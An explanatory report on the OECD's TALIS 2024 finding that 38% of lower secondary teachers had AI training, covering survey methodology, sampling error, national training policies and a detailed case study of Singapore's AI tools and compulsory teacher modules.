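# How many teachers have been trained in AI: the OECD's country figures and the policies behind them

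## What the OECD reported and how the survey measured it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has run the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) of teachers and school principals four times since 2008. In the latest round, in 2024, teachers reported for the first time whether their recent training had covered artificial intelligence (AI). On average across OECD countries, 38% of lower secondary teachers, whose pupils are roughly 11 to 15 years old, said it had. Among participating education systems, the share was highest in Singapore, at 76%, and lowest in France, at 9%. It was also above 60% in Korea, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

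These AI training rates measure only whether AI came up at all in the training a teacher did over a single year, and that year ended before most of the national programmes now in the news had begun. Ranking countries by them therefore shows only to some extent how well governments have prepared their teachers for AI.

### When the figures came out

The OECD published the training rates on 7 October 2025. Its press release that day (OECD, 2025) gave the figures for Singapore, France and the average, and *Developing teacher expertise*, the fourth chapter of the OECD's full TALIS report, gives a fuller account.

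The figures drew fresh attention when the OECD published its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (the Outlook) on 20 January 2026, the date on its *Launch of the 2026 Digital Education Outlook* (2026). The Outlook is about generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content on request. A box in its overview chapter notes that the take-up of training varies widely between countries in TALIS 2024. Neither the box, the Outlook's web page nor the accompanying blog post, OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026), gives any rates, but readers can check them in chapter 4 of the TALIS report.

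The Outlook is mostly about pupils. Its main finding, as the OECD (2026) summarises it, is that general-purpose chatbots help students produce better work without necessarily helping them learn, and that the advantage disappears, or sometimes reverses, in exams taken without the tool. The clearest example is a trial in Turkish high school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024). It compared students who practised with a standard chatbot, a tutoring version set up to give hints instead of answers, or only their usual materials. Compared with the usual materials, practice scores were 48% higher with the standard chatbot and 127% higher with the tutoring version. In a later exam without AI, the standard chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with only the usual materials, while the tutoring group scored about the same as that group. The OECD concludes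 that generative AI supports learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, so much depends on what teachers know about it.

### How TALIS 2024 chose its teachers

The survey grew from 24 education systems in 2008 to 38 in 2013, 48 in 2018 and 55 in 2024 (Burke, 2025, *Results from TALIS 2024*). Most of these systems are countries, but a few are parts of countries, such as Shanghai and the Canadian province of Alberta. Belgium appears three times, once as a whole and once for each of its Flemish and French Communities. Germany, the United Kingdom and India did not take part, so "highest" and "lowest" refer only to the systems that did.

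According to the OECD, the organisers in each country randomly selected about 200 schools and then 20 teachers within each school, or roughly 4,000 teachers per country. Each school's leader filled in a separate questionnaire. Worldwide, about 280,000 teachers and school leaders in 17,000 schools took part. With 200 schools in each of the 55 education systems, the total would have been only 11,000 schools, so some systems must have surveyed many more than the standard design requires. Others have too few schools to follow it. Stomp's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* reports that some 3,500 teachers and principals in Singapore took part, across 145 secondary schools and 10 private ones.

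Some systems also ran optional surveys of primary and upper secondary teachers, and the results suggest that the main figures may not apply to teachers in general. In the 15 systems with data for both primary and lower secondary teachers, primary teachers tended to report less AI training. The difference was 30 percentage points in Australia. Korea was the only country where primary teachers reported more.

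### What a teacher was answering

The use of AI for teaching and learning is one item in a list of topics. The OECD describes the results as the percentage of lower secondary teachers who report that the listed "topics were included in their professional learning activities during the last 12 months".

Professional learning includes courses, workshops and seminars, which 84% of teachers attended, as well as education conferences, formal qualification programmes, visits to other schools, teacher networks, and learning that teachers start on their own initiative. Teachers who reported training on AI therefore did not necessarily get it from a ministry or school. Those who reported none may still have had training on other topics, since nearly all teachers took part in some professional learning, from 87% in Kosovo to 100% in Singapore and several other systems. Across OECD systems, 74% of teachers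 had training that covered knowledge of their own subject, 67% had training on how to teach with digital tools, and 38% had training on AI.

Because the item uses the word "included", teachers can answer yes however little of their training covered AI. A teacher could truthfully do so after a one-hour webinar on chatbots, a 60-hour course on AI in the classroom, or a day of training on digital tools in general that included a twenty-minute demonstration of ChatGPT. Each of these three teachers would count once.

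TALIS did not record how long the activities lasted. The OECD warns that its count of activities may mislead for this reason, since teachers who do fewer activities may be doing longer ones. The same caution applies at least as much to the AI item. Suppose 60% of teachers in one country have had a single hour of training on AI, and 20% in another have had 30 hours. The first country has three times the training rate but has provided 0.6 hours of training per teacher, against 6 hours in the second.

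The rate also doesn't measure what the training contained, whether it was compulsory, or how good it was. In TALIS, 55% of teachers said their professional learning had improved their teaching "quite a bit" or "a lot", but that answer covers everything they did in the year. The OECD does collect training hours in a different study, the Survey of Adult Skills, in which teachers' most recent training activity lasted 26 hours on average. That average covers training on any topic, so it can't be used to estimate the length of AI training.

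The survey defined AI broadly. *Teaching for today's world*, the first chapter of the OECD's TALIS report, defines it as "the capacity for computers to perform tasks traditionally thought to involve human intelligence", such as making predictions, suggesting decisions and generating text. Besides chatbots, this covers speech and image recognition, smart robots, and learning analytics, which is software that looks for patterns in data about pupils. A course on a program that picks each pupil's next exercise from earlier answers would count as AI training, and schools had such programs years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

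It is hard to tell how much this matters. Of the teachers who had used AI, about 68% used it to learn about or summarise a topic and 64% to generate lesson plans, but only 25% used it to review data on pupils' participation or performance. Most of that sounds like generative AI. Teachers were not asked a comparable follow-up question about their training. Much of the training in 2023 and 2024 was probably about chatbots too, but the mix could be quite different in a country with a long-standing programme of adaptive learning software.

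### The rates by country

Chapter 4 of the TALIS report gives exact rates for the highest and lowest systems and for the French Community of Belgium. Four countries exceeded 60%, but the chapter gives no exact rates for the three below the highest. The summary page for OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* says teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were the most likely to report AI training, which puts the Emirates second. For Japan and the United States, the chapter's discussion supports only a range, above the lowest system's rate but no higher than 60%.

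| Education system | AI training rate, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 76% (highest) |
| United Arab Emirates | over 60% (second) |
| Kazakhstan | over 60% |
| Korea | over 60% |
| **OECD average** | **38%** |
| Japan | between 9% and 60% |
| United States | between 9% and 60% |
| French Community of Belgium | 16% |
| France | 9% (lowest) |

No earlier round of the survey included this item, so the figures don't show whether a country was improving. The OECD finds the average surprisingly high, given how recently AI had spread, and takes it as a sign that training can adapt quickly. About 29% of teachers reported a high need for training in AI, more than for any other topic on the list, and almost 20% reported a need and had received no such training. Teachers with more than ten years' experience were more likely than those in their first five years to report a high need (30% against 24%),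 but slightly less likely to have taken part in AI training (37% against 40%).

### Which average

The OECD average is the unweighted mean of the member systems' rates, so Iceland counts as much as the United States. This is a sensible way to describe the typical country, but it does not give the share of all teachers in the OECD who have had training. If one country had 2,000 teachers and a rate of 60%, and another had 200,000 teachers and a rate of 20%, the unweighted mean would be 40%, although only about 20% of the teachers in the two countries together would have had the training. The average also leaves out non-members that took part in the survey, including three of the four countries at the top of the table (Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates).

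The sources agree on 38% for AI training. They also agree on Singapore's training rate. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the world federation of teachers' unions, gives it as almost 76%, so "about 75%" and "76%" refer to the same result. This rate is easily confused with the share of teachers who had *used* AI in their work during the year, which was also about 75% in Singapore and in the United Arab Emirates.

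Published averages for that second measure, the AI use rate, vary more. Chapter 1 of the TALIS report gives around one in three teachers. The Outlook's overview chapter gives 36% and specifies that this is the average across OECD countries. The OECD's web page for the same Outlook gives 37%, and Education International gives 41%.

Rounding or a small revision of the data could explain a gap of one point, but not five. The most likely explanation for the larger gap is that the union federation's figure averages a wider group of systems, even though the article describes it as covering the OECD. Adding non-members such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would raise the mean. The press release of October 2025 also gives higher figures than the report, with 73% of AI-using teachers using it to summarise topics and 69% to plan lessons, compared with 68% and 64%. Similarly, the Outlook's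 web page has 57% of teachers agreeing that AI helps with lesson plans, compared with around 50% in chapter 1. None of these pages explains the difference. If a single figure for AI use is needed, 36% is the safest because its source specifies the average behind it.

### The twelve months that count

The AI training rate covers only the 12 months before each teacher filled in the questionnaire, so the exact period differs a little from teacher to teacher.

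Singapore's teachers answered the survey between April and August 2024, Stomp reports. The 12-month window covered by the survey therefore opened in April 2023 for the earliest respondents and closed in August 2024 for the last. Singapore's 76% does not count training before April 2023, which includes the first few months after ChatGPT's release, or training after August 2024.

The window limits which policies can explain the rates. A programme launched in 2025 cannot have raised a country's rate, however many teachers it has reached. An early programme may not show up either. A country that trained all its teachers in 2022 and then stopped would have a rate near zero, because teachers whose only AI training was two years earlier had to answer no.

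Fieldwork dates also differed between systems, and in 2024 a few months could visibly affect the results. If the share of teachers with AI training in the preceding year were rising by two percentage points a month, a system that ran the survey in August would come out ten points above an otherwise identical one that ran it in March. That rate would be fast but not absurd for the period just after ChatGPT's release.

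### How precise the rates are

TALIS surveys a sample of teachers, so each rate has some sampling error. Chapter 4 discusses the AI rates without giving their standard errors, the usual measure of that error, but they are easy to estimate roughly.

Take a system with a rate of 60% and 4,000 responding teachers. If the organisers had drawn the teachers one by one from the whole country, the standard error would be

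√(0.60 × 0.40 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0077, or about 0.8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here 1.5 points. (If the survey were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) But this interval is too narrow, because teachers in the same school often attend the same training day, so 20 answers from one school carry less information than 20 answers from 20 schools. The standard correction multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of teachers per school and ρ, normally between 0 and 1, measures how similar colleagues' answers are. With 20 teachers per school and an assumed ρ of 0.15, the factor is 3.85. The standard error rises to 1.5 points, and the interval around the 60% estimate widens to 57% to 63%.

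TALIS 2024 also used a rotated questionnaire, in which different teachers receive different sets of questions. This keeps the form short but yields fewer answers to each rotated question. If only half of the teachers in each school had received the AI question, there would be 2,000 answers instead of 4,000, but also only ten per school, and so less overlap between colleagues' answers. On the same assumptions, the margin of error would rise only from 3.0 points to 3.3.

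With margins like these, the 67-point gap between France and Singapore is far too large to be due to sampling. Under these assumptions, even the 7-point gap between France and the French Community of Belgium would be more than chance. The order of countries with similar rates is less reliable. Two systems with true rates near 60% could easily differ by 4 points in the survey just because of which schools and teachers were sampled.

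A confidence interval covers only the error that comes from drawing a sample. It does not cover non-response bias, which arises when the teachers who answer differ from those who do not. Suppose that 70% of the selected teachers respond and 60% of them have had AI training, but only 40% of the non-respondents have. The true rate is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. The survey estimate would still be 60%, with an interval of 57% to 63% that excludes the true rate, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without removing the bias. The OECD puts an asterisk beside systems where it sees a higher risk of this bias. In the TALIS chapters on teachers' backgrounds and training, Alberta, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway have an asterisk for their lower secondary results. Singapore, Korea, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, France, Japan and the United States do not, so serious bias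 is less likely in their results but still possible.

TALIS relies solely on teachers' own reports, and nobody checked their answers against attendance records. In its country note for Korea, the OECD points out that social and cultural context may shape these reports and advises caution in comparing countries. Answers to the AI item may also depend on what teachers remember and what they call AI. For example, two teachers could attend identical half-day sessions on digital tools, in which the trainer spends ten minutes on automatic translation. One, who works in a country where the ministry talks about AI constantly, might later remember the session as training that included AI. The other might remember a session about translation software and answer no. If the first kind of teacher is more common in some countries than in others, part of the difference between those countries' rates reflects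 how people there talk about AI, and TALIS offers no way to work out how large that part is.

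## Technology training for teachers before the 2024 survey

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years before teachers answered TALIS 2024. That left governments little time to build anything new. The quickest way to train teachers in AI was to add it to the existing courses, websites and rules for digital technology training. Some countries had far more of these than others.

### Digital training in 2018

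The previous round of TALIS, in 2018, provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. *Teacher digital competences* (Foster, 2023) reports that, on average across the OECD, 60% of lower secondary teachers had received training that covered digital technology in the year before the survey. According to *Providing opportunities for continuous development*, the training chapter of the OECD's 2018 report, 18% of teachers reported a high need for such training.

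Among teachers who had taken digital training within the year, 17.6% still reported a high need for more, only slightly below the share among those who had taken none. Since 60% of teachers had taken such training, this group made up about 10.6% of all teachers, well over half of the 18% who reported a high need. The OECD suggests that they may have found the training poor, wanted to go further, or needed to keep up with a field that changes quickly. A high reported need therefore does not reliably show that a country provides little training.

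In Japan, 39% of teachers reported a high need for digital training, as did 30% in Kazakhstan, both well above average. The other five countries whose policies the following sections describe (Singapore, Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and the United States) are not on the OECD's list of high-need countries, where the lowest figure is 30%. In Korea, more teachers had digital training in 2018 than in 2013, and fewer reported a high need for it.

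The seven countries differed more visibly in how much training of any kind their teachers did. In France, 83% of teachers had done some in the past year, the lowest share in the survey. The OECD average was 94%. French teachers took part in fewer than three types of training on average, while teachers in Kazakhstan took part in six. More than 90% of teachers in Singapore had attended a course or seminar in person, compared with no more than half in France and Japan. Over 85% of teachers in Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates had taken part in coaching and lesson observation as part of a formal school arrangement, compared with under 20% in France.

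This affects how fast a new topic can spread among teachers, though it isn't specifically about technology. If each type of activity had a one in ten chance of touching on AI, independently of the others, a teacher who did three types would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of meeting the topic at least once. For a teacher who did six, the chance would be 47%.

Participation in digital training also rises and falls. In Finland, the share of teachers who had such training rose by 27 percentage points between 2013 and 2018, when a new curriculum put more weight on digital resources. Between 2018 and 2024 it fell by 25 points, while the average across systems rose by 12, according to chapter 4 of the TALIS 2024 report. The 2024 figure did not count training from earlier years, so the fall presumably does not mean that Finnish teachers lost what they had learned. France's share also fell, by 6 points,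 and was the lowest of any system in 2024.

### How a government can raise the rate

Governments have roughly six ways to get more teachers into training: required hours, paid time, a central provider, free online modules, links to promotion or a licence, and money for schools to buy courses. Most countries combine several.

The bluntest policy is to make a set amount of training, or training on a set subject, a condition of the job. Italy made training in digital skills compulsory for working teachers from the 2023–24 school year. Teachers train outside their teaching hours, and a central government fund covers the costs. Foster finds little evidence so far that such requirements improve teaching more than incentives do, and warns that they can widen gaps between teachers if good courses are not available to everyone.

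Paid time means that teachers train during working hours or teach fewer lessons to make room for training. Czechia offers it to a small group of teachers called "ICT methodologists", who help colleagues use technology and draw up their school's digital strategy. They teach less and must take specific courses, and they can pass on what they learn to the other teachers at their school.

A central provider is a public body that designs and runs courses for the whole country, so adding a new topic takes one decision instead of hundreds. Ireland merged several organisations into one such service, Oide. Its digital technology division runs courses, workshops and seminars, online and in person, and advises schools on their devices and networks.

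Free online modules can reach every teacher at once, including those far from a training centre. Serbia's national platform, ZUOVEdu, offers courses to all educators and official certificates to those who complete them. The TALIS 2024 report gives a total of nearly 360,000 participants between 2019 and 2024 and an average of at least four courses per educator, so the total must count attendances, and probably no more than 90,000 people took part. Serbian teachers still named money and time among their obstacles to training. Putting a course online also does not guarantee that teachers will take it. According to Teacher magazine, only 36% of teachers in TALIS 2018 had taken any online training.

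Some governments tie training to promotion or to the licence to teach. In Georgia, teachers need credits from professional learning to keep or raise their status, which ranges from practitioner to mentor. Higher status brings higher pay. From 2016, Georgia replaced some compulsory activities with optional ones so that teachers could choose more of what they studied.

The last policy is to give schools money for courses of their choice. New Zealand's ministry funds training in seven national priorities, including "digital fluency", and regional panels decide on each application according to local needs. Before Italy made digital training compulsory, it gave money to teachers instead, through an electronic card with €500 a year for courses, books, software or conference tickets.

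Most of these policies increase training in general, and only some affect what teachers study. In a country where 95% of teachers already train every year, requiring more hours would do little to raise the share trained in AI unless someone also added AI to the programme. A central provider or an online platform can add it within weeks, but a points system for promotion can steer teachers towards AI only if AI courses exist and earn points.

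### How many systems required digital training

Before ChatGPT, school systems commonly required teachers to do some training, but it was uncommon for them to require digital training. In 2013, 23 of the 35 systems for which the OECD had data required lower secondary teachers to do some professional learning, either to keep their jobs or to gain promotion or a pay rise. Singapore had no such requirement, yet its teachers' participation rate in professional learning was among the highest.

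Foster's comparison of 29 countries and jurisdictions looks at digital skills specifically. In 24 of them, the national authorities had rules or guidelines on teachers' digital skills. Most of the binding rules, however, applied to people still training to become teachers:

| National policy on teachers' digital skills | Trainee teachers | Working teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | 15 | 3 |
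| Guidelines only | 8 | 14 |
| Left entirely to regional or local government | 1 | 6 |
| None of these | 5 | 6 |

The three countries with binding rules for working teachers generally use them as criteria for evaluating teachers rather than as a requirement to take a course. The imbalance between rules for trainees and rules for working teachers matters for the TALIS figures, because a rule for trainees takes decades to reach the whole profession. In 2018, only 56% of teachers in the OECD had learned to teach with digital technology during their initial training.

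Spain published a new framework for teachers' digital skills in 2022, with six levels from A1 to C2, like those for foreign languages. Teachers can reach the two lowest levels by completing a minimum number of training hours, passing a test or holding a relevant degree. Certification is voluntary, but every region committed to certifying at least 80% of its primary and secondary teachers before the end of 2025, so the regions had a reason to offer courses during the months that TALIS 2024 covers.

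Spain, Austria, Estonia, Ireland and Lithuania keep their digital frameworks separate from their general standards for teachers. Foster sees this as an advantage when a technology such as generative AI arrives, because a ministry can update the digital framework without revising the general standards. The drawback is that teachers may come to see technology as separate from ordinary teaching.

*Policies for the digital transformation of school education* (Boeskens and Meyer, 2025) presents a larger and more recent policy survey, published for the OECD. It covers 37 jurisdictions and topics including national strategies, funding for digital resources, teacher training and the monitoring of results. The survey's reference date is January 2025, according to *Policy Survey on School Education in the Digital Age* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), which also notes that many of the jurisdictions had made digital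 education a high priority. Teachers had already answered TALIS 2024 by then, so Foster's older count is the better guide to the policies in force when ChatGPT was released.

Countries still seem to prefer advice to obligation. *Teacher policies to support the use of digital resources in the classroom* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises a September 2025 OECD report of the same name. According to the summary, most countries by then had national initiatives to help teachers use digital resources, and some had initiatives on AI. A number of countries, including Korea, had added digital skills to teachers' professional standards or job descriptions, but few assessed those skills when they evaluated teachers. Eurydice (2026), the European network that compares national education systems, finds that about two-thirds of systems have digital skills frameworks for training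 working teachers. These frameworks are usually recommended, whereas those for trainee teachers are typically mandatory.

### What teachers say stops them

TALIS gives teachers a list of possible barriers to training and asks whether they agree that each applies to them. In 2018, 54% of teachers in the OECD said that training clashed with their work schedule, 48% that there were no incentives to take part, and 45% that it cost too much.

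By 2024, 63% of teachers said they lacked time for training because of other commitments, almost 60% reported timetable clashes, and 46% reported cost. Lack of incentives came fourth and lack of relevant courses fifth, so neither exceeded 46%. In more than half of systems, teachers in rural schools were more likely to name distance as a barrier. In 12 systems, teachers in public schools were more likely than those in private schools to say that no relevant training was on offer.

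Countries varied widely around these averages. In 2018, 88% of teachers in Korea and 87% in Japan reported timetable clashes as a barrier to training, compared with 20% in Georgia. In Portugal and Saudi Arabia, 85% cited a lack of incentives, compared with 15% in Estonia and Kazakhstan. In 2024, Korea had the highest share for both time-related barriers, and Kazakhstan still had the lowest for incentives. The French Community of Belgium had the highest share reporting a lack of relevant courses, which fits its low rate of AI training.

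Otherwise, the barriers teachers report are poor predictors of who trains. Korean teachers complain most about time, yet over 60% of them had AI training. In France, 46% of lower secondary teachers reported timetable clashes in 2018, below the OECD average, but France had the lowest participation of all. One likely reason is that teachers notice a clash only when there is a course they want or are expected to attend.

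There is some evidence that policy can lower these barriers. Between 2013 and 2018, the period of Georgia's reform, the share of Georgian teachers reporting timetable clashes fell by 12 percentage points. In Italy, which introduced its €500 card in those years, the share reporting clashes fell by about 4 points and the share reporting a lack of incentives fell by 13. The OECD suggests that these reforms could explain the falls in timetable clashes, though a before-and-after comparison in two countries can't rule out other causes.

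### The first responses to ChatGPT

The earliest official reactions to ChatGPT were more about whether pupils should have access to it than about what teachers should know. New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped the block in May. Several Australian states also had it blocked in public schools when the 2023 school year began. By the end of that year, Australia's education ministers had agreed on a national framework for using generative AI in schools.

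Guidance came more slowly. When UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in spring 2023, fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. That September, UNESCO published guidance for governments that recommended a minimum age of 13 for using such tools in class and called for teacher training. The first courses for teachers appeared at about the same time, many from outside government. In the United States, for example, the non-profit online lesson providers Code.org and Khan Academy worked with partners to offer a free series called *AI 101 for Teachers*.

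Bans, guidance and courses would have affected the AI training rate in different ways. Blocking pupils' access to AI tools doesn't train teachers, although a school might hold a staff meeting to explain the block. Guidance counts only if teachers study it, alone or with colleagues, and regard that as professional learning. A course counts for teachers who took it before the survey. Systems that moved from a ban to guidance and then to courses would have had only a few months left to reach teachers.

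Many governments were still planning AI training for teachers in 2024. In an OECD policy survey that year, education systems set out their priorities for teachers' professional learning from 2025 to 2030, and the efforts they described included improving teaching with AI. Those plans came too late to affect TALIS 2024, so high training rates in that survey must have come from courses that were already running or from training that teachers found themselves.

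## AI training for teachers in Singapore

When the survey window opened in April 2023, Singapore offered its teachers few courses on AI. But it gave them a generous allowance of training time, and it had national institutions to provide training and an online platform for every teacher and pupil in the national school system. Over the next 16 months, secondary teachers probably learned about AI mostly through these channels or by experimenting with chatbots themselves. Apart from a course for trainee teachers, none of this training appears to have been compulsory.

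### Training time and who fills it

Since the late 1990s, every teacher in Singapore has been entitled to 100 hours of training a year, according to the online course provider FutureLearn. PIRLS 2016's *Teachers, Teacher Education, and Professional Development*, from an international study of reading, gives the same figure. Teachers may take far fewer hours than this. FutureLearn also reports that many schools reserve one fixed hour a week for training. That would come to about 40 hours over a 40-week school year, enough for several sessions on a new topic without teachers having to find extra time.

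The National Institute of Education (NIE), part of Nanyang Technological University, prepares new teachers and also runs courses for working ones. About 18,000 teachers a year use NIE's graduate and professional courses, according to an older, undated article from the publisher Tudor Rose. The Ministry of Education's Academy of Singapore Teachers relies more on teachers training each other. In Schoolbag's *Moving forward with SkillsFuture for Educators*, the academy's then head, Chua-Lim Yen Ching, cited over 300 networks in which teachers learn together and more than 150 teachers who had volunteered to run workshops that year.

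The known AI courses from before the window were small. NIE's *Raising AI Literacy Among Educators* describes a webinar in November 2020 where just over 100 educators tried a simple model that predicted students' grades. *Preparing educators for the AI-enhanced future* (Looi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more thorough course at NIE for 19 teachers in middle management. It ran for 18 hours over six weekly sessions, from 27 January to 3 March 2023, and schools released the participants from teaching. They built image classifiers, tried ChatGPT, examined tutoring software, designed lessons and discussed ethics, then planned how to use AI in their own schools.

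That course ended a month too early to count in TALIS, even for the teachers who answered first. It could still have raised the rate indirectly if the 19 managers trained their colleagues after April.

By July 2024, trainee teachers had to take a technology course at NIE that covered AI and data analytics, according to The Straits Times' *MOE's newest AI tools and how schools are using them* (2024). This requirement can explain very little of the 76%, because Singapore hired about 600 teachers in 2023, roughly 2% of a workforce of nearly 30,000, and many of them would not have thought of their initial training as professional learning.

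### A training plan without AI in it

In March 2020 Singapore's Ministry of Education launched SkillsFuture for Educators, a plan to help teachers decide what to study next. The ministry's *Learn for Life* (2020) lists the plan's six priority areas: assessment, adapting lessons to different pupils, inquiry-based learning, e-pedagogy, character and citizenship education, and support for pupils with special educational needs. AI is not on the list, and the nearest area is e-pedagogy, which the Academy of Singapore Teachers' *Infosheet on SkillsFuture for Educators (SFEd)* describes as using digital technology to make learning more active and personalised. Training on AI tools fits under that heading, so the ministry could add it without redesigning the plan.

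Each area has four levels of practice, from "emergent" to "leading". Teachers judge their own level and decide how to move up. Chua-Lim assured those worried about their annual review that the choice was theirs. The launch announcement included no target for how many teachers should take part and no number of training hours.

A later research summary suggests that the plan had a modest effect on classroom practice. *Local Evidence Synthesis on SkillsFuture for Educators (SFEd)* (Low, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found most teachers at the emergent level in all areas of practice, and recommended improving the quality of the training. It does not assess AI skills separately, but if most teachers were beginners in e-pedagogy generally, it is unlikely that most had become experts in teaching with AI.

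### From ChatGPT to the EdTech Masterplan

In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Singapore Ministry of Education (2023) told Parliament that it was giving educators guidance and resources on such tools, and that some educators had formed professional discussion groups about them. Groups still meeting in April could have contributed to the training rate, since TALIS counts learning that teachers organise themselves.

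On 20 September 2023, then education minister Chan Chun Sing launched the EdTech Masterplan 2030, the ministry's plan for technology in schools. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *More Support for Schools and Students to Shape the Future of Learning* (2023) promised training opportunities for teachers, and consultants for each cluster of schools to help subject departments teach with technology. It included no compulsory course and no target for how many teachers to train. Schools were to adopt the measures gradually from 2024, so teachers who answered TALIS in April 2024 had experienced them for four months at most.

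The ministry released the AI tools a little sooner, through the Singapore Student Learning Space, an online platform it had launched in mid-2018 for all teachers and pupils in the national school system.

| AI tool | Available from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Learning System | June 2023 | Recommends work to each pupil on the basis of earlier answers |
| Mathematics feedback assistant | 2023 | Gives hints, suggested marks and feedback on each step |
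| English feedback assistant | December 2023 | Corrects spelling, grammar and sentence structure |
| Short answer feedback assistant | December 2023 | Drafts marks and comments on short answers in any subject |
| Authoring Copilot | June 2024 | Drafts lesson activities and quizzes from a teacher's instructions |

The feedback assistants are the most likely of the five tools to have affected teachers' answers in TALIS. In mid-2024 the Adaptive Learning System covered only upper primary mathematics and upper secondary geography, so lower secondary teachers had little reason to train in it. The Authoring Copilot came out after the survey had started.

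### How a new tool reaches a teacher

The short answer assistant shows how the parts of the system work together. The ministry put the tool in the Student Learning Space, so schools did not have to choose or install it. The ministry's educational technology division trains teachers to use each tool and to know what to do when something goes wrong, The Straits Times reports. The cluster consultants can raise the assistant with a school's science department. Inside the school, a School Staff Developer, who plans training with individual teachers, can set aside one of the weekly training hours for it, or a colleague who has tried it can demonstrate it.

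Teachers then use AI on a platform they already use for work. Lilian Teo, who heads biology at Pasir Ris Crest Secondary School, types questions and model answers into an online quiz before the lesson. The AI tool compares pupils' answers with the mark scheme and immediately gives them feedback, which Teo can refine. Teo used to rely on multiple-choice questions because they were easy to mark, but can now ask pupils to explain things in their own words.

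Any one of these sessions would count as AI training in TALIS, so one staff session in each of Singapore's 145 public secondary schools would have brought the rate close to 100%. Singapore could therefore have reached 76% without long courses or a legal duty to attend. The 76% rate is still the best measure of how many teachers the training reached, because the announcements of the 2020 plan and the 2023 masterplan contain no participation figures.

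### What Singapore's teachers reported

In Singapore, 75% of teachers had used AI in their teaching, about twice the OECD average, and 76% had training in it. At least 51% must therefore have done both (76 + 75 − 100), but up to 24% could have used AI without any training in the past year.

Teachers in Singapore were also optimistic about AI. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Singapore Teachers Embrace Digital Technologies and Benefit from Strong Professional Development* (2025) reports that 82% agreed that AI helps teachers write or improve lesson plans, compared with an OECD average of 53%, and 74% agreed that it can automate administrative tasks, compared with 45%. These are opinions about what AI can do. If the 82% refers to all teachers, at least 7% of teachers agreed without having used AI in their own teaching.

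Stomp gives a breakdown of what they used it for:

| Use of AI | Share of teachers in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Learning about or summarising a topic | 77% |
| Writing feedback to pupils or messages to parents | 69% |
| Creating lesson plans or activities | 65% |
| Helping pupils practise skills in realistic situations | 40% |
| Adjusting the difficulty of materials | 40% |
| Assessing or marking work | 34% |
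| Reviewing data on pupils | 28% |
| Supporting pupils with special educational needs | 16% |

These must be shares of the teachers who used AI, since 77% is more than the 75% who used it at all. About a quarter of all teachers (34% of 75%) therefore used it for marking. The ministry credits its own platforms and training for teachers' quick adoption of new technology, and three of its five AI tools help with marking or feedback. But the ministry's tools probably account for only part of the 75%, because teachers would more naturally use a chatbot for the most common task, reading up on a topic, and Stomp notes that they also used commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity.

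Teachers felt least prepared to help pupils with special educational needs. In Singapore, 38% felt able to design suitable tasks for them "quite a bit" or "a lot", against an OECD average of 62%. Singapore's figure was below average even though supporting these pupils had been a priority area of SkillsFuture for Educators for four years, since 2020. However, teachers in different countries may judge themselves by different standards.

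Some teachers struggled with new AI tools at first. Helen Tan-Lee, principal of Hillgrove Secondary School, told Stomp that more training and sessions with colleagues had helped them. Others found that having to check the output reduced the time the tools saved. Wong Mei Ting, who teaches at Anderson Primary School, could use the Authoring Copilot to plan a lesson in two or three days instead of about a week, but she had to translate instructions into English because the tool could not read Chinese.

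### The compulsory modules of 2026

Longer courses were available after the survey. In March 2025, for example, NIE ran a nine-hour, two-day course in which teachers presented lesson plans and used AI to assess their own development. It cost ministry teachers S$90 before tax and other fees, and members of the public S$495.

In September 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Education was still offering teachers AI training rather than requiring it. That month Patrick Tay, a member of parliament, asked if the ministry would measure and ensure basic skills in generative AI among all teachers. In its reply, *Foundational Gen AI Literacy and Skills for All Students, Teachers and Educators* (2025), the ministry said that teachers "have opportunities to attain foundational knowledge of AI". It would consider how to measure AI literacy later, because the technology was still changing.

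On 1 July 2026 the education minister, Desmond Lee, told newly qualified teachers about a Teacher AI Literacy Professional Learning Roadmap. He described a progression from basic knowledge and responsible use to lesson design, assessment and productivity (Lee, 2026, *Speech by Minister for Education Mr Desmond Lee*). It is meant to help teachers decide "when, how and whether" to use AI with their pupils. The more advanced training will cover marking scripts and grading projects, according to Ng (2026), *MOE to provide teachers with more support on using AI*.

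All teachers in primary schools, secondary schools and junior colleges must complete three online AI modules, according to *All primary, secondary and JC teachers to complete compulsory AI modules* (Tushara, 2026). The requirement became public in August. The first module, due by the end of 2026, covers the fundamentals of AI, including ethics, safety and responsible use. The other two, due by the end of 2027, cover age-appropriate use, the effects of AI on pupils' thinking, and ways of using AI to deepen learning. More advanced courses for particular subjects will be available from 2027.

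Each module takes 30 to 45 minutes, so the compulsory programme takes 1.5 to 2.25 hours. That is about 2% of one year's training entitlement and at most a quarter of the length of NIE's course in 2025.

Samuel Tan, a lead specialist in the ministry's educational technology division, told Tushara that some teachers "ran ahead quite fast, experimenting with it since 2023", and that the ministry saw a need for clear guidance. Candice Seet, a master teacher who trains other teachers at the Academy, said teachers differed in readiness and confidence. The plan also comes amid concern that pupils will use AI as a shortcut and stop thinking for themselves.

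The ministry would have less reason to make every teacher take a module on the fundamentals if it were confident that 76% of its secondary teachers had already learned them. Tan's account suggests that much of the early learning was informal and uneven, which would fit a system in which teachers chose their own topics and the ministry did not test the results. In March 2024, a month before the survey began, the Leader of the Opposition had already called for more investment in teachers' professional development in *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024).

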